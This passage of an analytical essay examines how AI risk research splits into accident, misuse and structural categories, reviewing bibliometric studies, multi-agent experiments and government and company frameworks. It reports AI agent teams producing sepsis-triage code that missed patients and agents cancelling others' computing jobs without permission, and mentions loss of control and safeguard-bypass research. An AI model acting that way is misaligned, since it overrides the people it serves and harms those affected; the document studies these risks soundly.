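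The best evidence that the division keeps disciplines apart concerns accidents and misuse, which engineers usually call safety and security. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation called for proposals under *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a programme for which it later announced $10.9 million. Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures co-sponsored the call. Qi, Huang and colleagues point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) that it excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against attackers under a separate programme. Someone who wanted a self-driving car to recognise stop signs both in fog and after a vandal had put stickers on them would have had to split the project in two.

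Different uses of the same word can also leave a risk unaddressed. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming these will include protection against attackers. The officials who write the rules come from a field that treats safety and security as separate, so they leave security out.

There is also some evidence of neglected problems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was specifically about multi-agent safety, the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Critics of the division would expect this kind of gap, because a researcher who tests one model for faults won't see the problem, and a security specialist has no attacker to study.

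### The case for dividing the work

The defence is that specialists work best with the methods they know, and that the methods differ. A safety engineer can use past data to estimate how often an accidental fault will occur, but a security engineer has to expect attackers to adapt and to look for the rare failures. Training might cut a chatbot's harmful replies to ordinary users from one in 100 to one in 10,000, while a skilled attacker can still get one every time. The safety engineer would then be right to report a hundredfold improvement, and the security engineer would be right to report a failure. Qi and colleagues argue for judging such measures separately against each kind of threat.

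A narrow specialism can also help. Security specialists study whether a chatbot's safeguards hold, whatever information they protect. Some critics dismiss research on bypassing these safeguards because the advice that chatbots then give, on building a bomb for example, is too naive to be dangerous. The research will still be useful if later models can give more dangerous advice.

*Building Trust* (2024) recommends that organisations set up "distinct yet parallel structures" for AI security and AI safety that collaborate in some areas. Qi and colleagues want regulators to name both objectives explicitly and draw on both sets of experts, but they don't ask for a merger either. The two sides therefore disagree more about how much contact the divided groups need than about whether to divide the work.

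### Measuring the separation

The best measurement so far comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who studied 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety. They had a language model read each paper and score it from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how seriously it discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it combines the two fields' ideas or methods. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high. The results below leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

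| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Low engagement** | Disengagement: 3,373 papers (95.4%) | Coexistence: 72 papers |
| **High engagement** | Confrontation: 32 papers | Bridging: 59 papers |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the scores. At first they agreed with the model only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Where they disagreed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. That raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, which probably overstate how well two independent judges would agree. Errors would affect the small groups most. If 2% of the papers the model classed as disengaged belonged elsewhere, the other three groups together would grow by about two fifths, though more than 93% of papers would still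 be disengaged.

The scores also can't show that "disengagement" is a deliberate refusal to engage, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it, because a paper gets that label simply by not discussing the other field. An engineer who writes about stopping a robot arm from hitting people may have no reason to mention ethics research.

Among the other 163 papers, about a third of the bridging and confronting ones dealt with moral reasoning or with teaching AI people's values, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged ones. No bridging or confronting paper dealt with robustness to attacks and unusual inputs, which was the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers. The two fields engage with each other over which values AI should serve, and engineers who work on reliability mostly take no part.

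All of this evidence compares ethics with safety, not the accident, misuse and structural framings with one another. The safety half of the sample combines work on faulty objectives, cyberattacks and races between companies, so specialists in misuse and specialists in accidents could ignore each other completely without affecting the result.

Co-authorship studies come a little closer to showing whether the division keeps disciplines apart, because they track people as well as topics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, and the 83.1% agrees with the separate figures for safety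 (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) only if the calculation excludes those authors. It therefore describes only the other half, who had used keywords from one field.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration is a feature of the co-authorship network as a whole. They also found that 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs were connected within five links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled, which is better evidence of a real separation.

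Some separation between research communities is normal, even where no taxonomy of risk divides them. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) looked at citations among researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision, three neighbouring parts of computer science. Each community cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have if authors had picked papers at random.

A direct test of whether the division keeps disciplines apart would have to sort papers by type of risk and record each author's training, because a computer scientist may write about biological weapons. *The AI risk repository* (2024) offers a scheme that might work for the sorting, since its seven domains include malicious use, failures of AI systems, and social and economic harm.

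The test would also need a baseline. Suppose that 60% of papers are about accidents, 30% about misuse and 10% about structural risk. If authors cited at random, 46% of citations would still be to papers in the same category (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Even a figure well above that could reflect ordinary habits, since virologists mostly cite virologists whatever they are writing about. Nobody seems to have made the useful comparison, which is whether virologists who work on AI cite engineers and political scientists less than virologists who work on, say, vaccine policy do.

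### Structural and systemic

Reinvention is hard to count, but one likely case appears in the comments on Krueger's 2023 post about accidents and misuse. The researcher Scott Emmons asked where the word "structural" came from, because the related work he knew, such as system safety, used "systemic". Another reader pointed him to the 2019 Lawfare article, which they had read on an introductory course.

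The structural framing and system safety come from different disciplines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose the word "structural" because social scientists contrast structure (the circumstances and incentives people face) with agency (what individuals choose to do). They credited social science for the idea and did not mention system safety. Engineers who work on system safety start from the system, and Dobbe calls safety an "emergent property" of technology, people and institutions together.

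Political scientists and engineers both concluded that harm can occur without a malfunction or a malicious actor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of the railways of 1914, and Kroll and colleagues write, from the engineering side, that many accidents happen "even when everything in a system works as intended". *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the engineers' word "systemic" for something close to the political scientists' idea of structural risk. It defines systemic risks as those that come from AI systems interacting with each other and with society, even when each one works exactly as designed.

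The ideas are not identical. A system-safety engineer looks for a controller who could prevent the harm, while a political scientist is often interested in cases where no such controller exists. This difference makes the separate vocabularies a bigger problem, because each field has something the other lacks. Engineers have a step-by-step method for finding hazards, and political scientists have theories of why rivals take risks that both regret. Someone who searches only for "structural risk" may find the theories and miss the method. Emmons lost little in this case, since a stranger answered him in the same thread.

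### Teams of AI agents

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 show that researchers can work across the division. Both concern AI agents that behave acceptably alone but worse in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) takes its explanation from social psychology. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané reported that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are present, and called this diffusion of responsibility. The paper also draws on Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster and on economists' work on why organisations fail.

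In their main experiment, AI agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but they could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. Keeping to the budget meant treating at most 14 people and missing at least half of the cases.

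Srinivasan and colleagues compared programs written by a single agent with programs written by a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's models, with about 30 runs for each arrangement. The gap between teams and single agents was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. Its teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than its single agents' programs, or about 16 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how its teams will behave on another task.

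Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points better than teams. When the researchers allowed for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on the sepsis task, with two reservations. A language model labelled the behaviours with access to how each run had ended, although it was instructed not to reason backwards from the result. On the news task, the same behaviours explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

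Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down what the whole system had to do to be safe, and to give one programmer responsibility for that and authority to change anyone's code. Safety managers would already be familiar with giving one person that responsibility and authority.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied something closer to structural risk. Their agents served people who wanted different things from one shared resource. They compared a single agent acting for everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, across 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives results for two of the models they tested, with teams whose members could message each other. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible.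 The third shows the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

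In the fourth setting, which covered group meals and trips, the single agent honoured one person's particular request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams also failed in a way that resembles the bystander effect. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher. A group score can therefore reward treating individuals badly, an objection ethics researchers often make to such scores.

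*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of the group even more cleanly. In one experiment, agents in groups of nine chose between services after receiving random numbers. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same numbers and agents picked each service almost equally often in both, yet the collective results differed markedly for two of the models, for a reason that no test of individual choices would have found.

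So the gap in the companies' 80 papers has begun to close, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported both of the team studies. The division into categories may not have caused the gap, since few people were using teams of AI agents in 2022 and interest grew as the agents improved. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked every multi-agent topic it covered in the top 30 of 105 research areas. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds the subject, and one contributor had support from a British research council, the Swiss defence procurement agency and OpenAI. Funders sometimes pay for work that falls between the categories, although a subject with its own foundation and workshops could become another separate speciality.

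The two team studies are better evidence that ideas cross between disciplines than that people do. Srinivasan and colleagues could learn about bystanders from a 1968 paper, just as AI researchers had borrowed from safety engineering without many safety engineers joining them. Their remedy also depends on someone being in charge. Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a lead agent helped teams share a computing budget, but warned that shared workspaces that form on their own may have nobody to appoint one. Political scientists have long studied that problem between states.

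## What official risk frameworks keep and leave out

Governments and AI companies use a fairly small set of documents to decide which AI dangers to test for, regulate and spend money on. Most of these documents cover misuse in detail, along with loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the authority of the people running it. They give much less space to races between companies or states. No one is in charge of these races, so there is unlikely to be an office that writes documents about them.

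### Three categories and eight risks

In the International AI Safety Report for 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe eight risks under three headings. Malicious use covers crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable behaviour and loss of control. The systemic risks are job losses and loss of human autonomy. Malicious use takes up about 26 pages, malfunctions 13 and systemic risks 12.

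The 2025 edition covered six systemic topics, including market concentration and the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't. For 2026 the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities, which meant dropping bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. He argued that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that the new report would complement a United Nations scientific panel with wider concerns. This division of work is sensible if officials read what both produce.

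The contributors come from a wider range of fields than the topics suggest. Shalaleh Rismani, who applied hazard analysis to insulin dosing, was a core writer. The writing group included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, as well as Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment". John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, was a senior adviser, and Dobbe and Dafoe reviewed drafts informally. Yet competition between developers is not one of the eight risks.

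*The AI Risk Spectrum* shows one way competition is left out. Its "systemic" category includes mass unemployment and concentrated power, but it classes races between companies as a "risk amplifier", together with accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate. This is reasonable, because competition makes every other risk worse, but an official who assigns each listed risk to a department will leave the amplifiers unassigned.

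### Why Google DeepMind set structural risks aside

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts risks by who, if anyone, has bad intentions, because the remedy depends on it. In misuse, the user is the adversary, so the developer tries to keep dangerous abilities out of the user's reach. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary, so the developer tries to train it better and, in case that fails, treats it as an untrusted insider, an idea from computer security. Mistakes have no adversary, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The paper traces structural risks to incentives and culture.

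The researchers then left mistakes and structural risks out of scope. They expected ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and releasing a system in stages, to work as well on AI mistakes as it has on human ones. They described structural risks as "a much bigger category, often with each risk requiring a bespoke approach". Such risks are also harder for an AI developer to address, because they often require new norms or institutions.

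A laboratory would understandably prefer remedies it can reuse. A system that detects dangerous requests can help against both a would-be poisoner and a hacker. An agreement between Washington and Beijing about tracking submarines would do nothing for call-centre workers, and neither measure would protect anyone's privacy. This is a good argument about who should do the work, but it doesn't show that the risks are small. The argument is weaker for incentives inside a company. Uber set its own bonuses and staffing and could have changed them without a new institution.

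The paper's lead author was Rohin Shah, who had complained that the word "structural" lets companies avoid responsibility. Allan Dafoe, who helped introduce the category in 2019, was a co-author. To address structural risks, they and their colleagues called for wider agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. They also thought that some of their technical work would help regulators. If developers could train a model to follow any goal, a government could require it to obey a rule that is hard to define precisely, such as a ban on manipulating voters.

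### What the law makes developers assess

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 independent experts completed a code of practice, which the chairs of its safety chapter describe as a voluntary way to comply with those duties. The Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale dangers that come from the abilities of the most advanced models. A chemical weapon designed with a chatbot's help would therefore count as a systemic risk under the Act and as malicious use in Bengio's report.

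CSET lists four risks that companies following the code must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company estimates the likelihood and severity, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and keeps adding safeguards until it is. The company must also look for other risks. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, notes in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that these range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes.

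This wider search could identify structural risks, but under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), each company that provides models assesses its own. If several companies' models cause harm by interacting, each company could honestly report that its own model was safe.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, is narrower. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve an AI that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This definition would exclude automated pricing software that overcharged three million tenants by $400 each. The total would be $1.2 billion,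 but it would not come from a single incident, and the software would have done none of the listed things.

Loss of control, which began as a concern of accident researchers, appears much more often in official frameworks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found it in the California law, the EU code and a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

### Competition in the companies' own frameworks

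The laws look alike partly because lawmakers borrowed from the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Under its April 2025 version, OpenAI tracked risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company tests models for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards when it finds them.

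These frameworks mention competition, usually as a reason to adjust a company's precautions. OpenAI reserved the right to loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce the change and check that overall risk would not rise much. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), substantially rewritten in February of that year, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. As with the five hypothetical developers, a careful company has good reason to want others to follow its recommendations, but rivals are not obliged to.

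Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This partly addresses Barkett and colleagues' concern that AI companies run too many of their own safety tests, though only at Anthropic.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 President Trump named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

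Misuse specialists mainly study cybersecurity and biosecurity, and accident researchers study something close to model control. "Accountability" could include a structural question, such as who is responsible when several companies' agents cause harm together, but only if the science advisers chose to read it that way.

The Super Intelligence Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will set up a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The task force builds on an accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". A joint promise is at least the right form of remedy for a race between rivals, but any one company could still profit by quietly breaking it. The task force also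 has no statutory authority, as *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) pointed out.

Federal money and testing have followed similar priorities. In June, Trump ordered agencies to find funding for AI cybersecurity and hire more security staff (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He also called for classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a clearinghouse for fixing software flaws. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading companies met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about the rules for advanced models.

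| Document or body | Risks it names | Legal force | Place of structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | None; it makes no policy recommendations | Jobs and human autonomy |
| Google DeepMind's approach, April 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | None | Named, then left out of scope |
| EU code of practice | Mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Only if a developer identifies it |
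| California's SB 53 | Mass-casualty weapons, crimes by unsupervised AI, loss of control | Binding | Almost none |
| Super Intelligence Force's report request | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, model control and accountability | None | Possibly under accountability |

### Are structural risks still theoretical?

One defence of these priorities is that structural harms haven't happened yet. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford sorted the dangers of AI agents into DeepMind's four areas and wrote that the structural ones "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". Stein studied 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents do things such as search the web, edit files or send money.

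Stein nevertheless explained how such harms could arise. Agents act quickly, and those built on the same model tend to act alike, so many could withdraw money at once in an "agent bank run". Suppose that 10,000 people let agents manage their savings at one bank, and that each agent has a 1% chance of moving the money out each day. If the agents act independently, about 100 customers leave each day, and it is practically impossible for 200 to leave on the same day. If the agents all react identically, nobody leaves on 99 days out of 100, and everybody leaves on the other day. Each agent behaves the same way in both cases, so the bank could not find out which case it faces by testing one agent.

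The claim that these risks are theoretical comes from Stein's review of earlier research. Stein's own data can't confirm it because they cover published tools and downloads, not the harm agents cause or how often they use a tool. The data do show that the conditions for such harm are developing. Tools that let agents change something, rather than only read or analyse it, grew from 27% of use, measured by downloads, in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Payment tools were among the fast-growing, higher-stakes ones, and Stein tracked them in a trial with Britain's financial authorities. The trial is a small exception, since governments generally test only for misuse and loss of control.

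Events since then make "mostly theoretical" look too strong. The Hugging Face attack depended on hundreds of agents working together, although their misalignment explains much of the harm. Experiments in which teams of agents wasted a shared budget are weaker evidence, because they were simulations. AI is now uncovering so many software flaws that security teams already face something like the flood Stein imagined for government websites and emergency lines. A large financial cascade caused by AI agents remains hypothetical, but the Flash Crash of 2010 shows that much simpler programs can set one off.

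Stein's claim also concerns only agents. People have already observed the fall in call-centre employment and the pressure on Uber's engineers, which are harms or causes of harm, though the share due to AI or to competition is uncertain.

### Rules that go by other names

The documents suggest that the structural framing changed who took part in the debate more than it changed what governments regulate. Most of the political scientists and economists joined the debate before the framing appeared, but its proponents did come to help write official reports. The claim about regulation holds for the frameworks in the table, but governments also regulate structural harms under older laws that do not use the word "structural".

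Competition law is the clearest case. American law has forbidden monopolisation since 1890, and in 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to examine the investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in AI developers. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman is now one of the task force's leaders. So the government has binding powers over one of the structural harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed. But the same law can obstruct the remedy for another, because a court might treat rivals as a cartel if they agreed to delay their products for longer safety tests.

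Labour law also predates AI. Large American employers must give 60 days' notice of mass lay-offs, whatever the cause. The EU's AI Act classes software that hires or manages workers as high-risk, which may protect people from unfair decisions but not from losing their jobs to automation. Most new measures are still proposals. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) groups the options into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans* (December 2026) comes from a task force that SCSP, Eric Schmidt's think tank, ran with Nvidia, which sells the chips that automation depends on. Guggenheim reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed a letter calling for policies to deal with AI's social and economic effects. The signatures are good evidence that economists have joined the debate,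 and the need for a letter suggests that legislation has lagged behind.

In security policy, the strongest counterexample is the US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. They are binding and have large economic effects, and officials justified them by citing the balance of power between states. But they are meant to keep the United States ahead, a strategy that Danzig criticised in 2018. Arms control would address the dangers between rivals more directly, but it has achieved little. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement included no inspections or penalties.

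Calls for stronger limits have grown. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quoted Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, who wanted to ban superintelligent AI and AI that improves itself. Foreign developers could continue under an American ban, so removing the pressure to race would also require a treaty. Stan noted that Europe ratified a treaty in May 2026, probably the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy. That convention binds the states that join it but excludes national defence.
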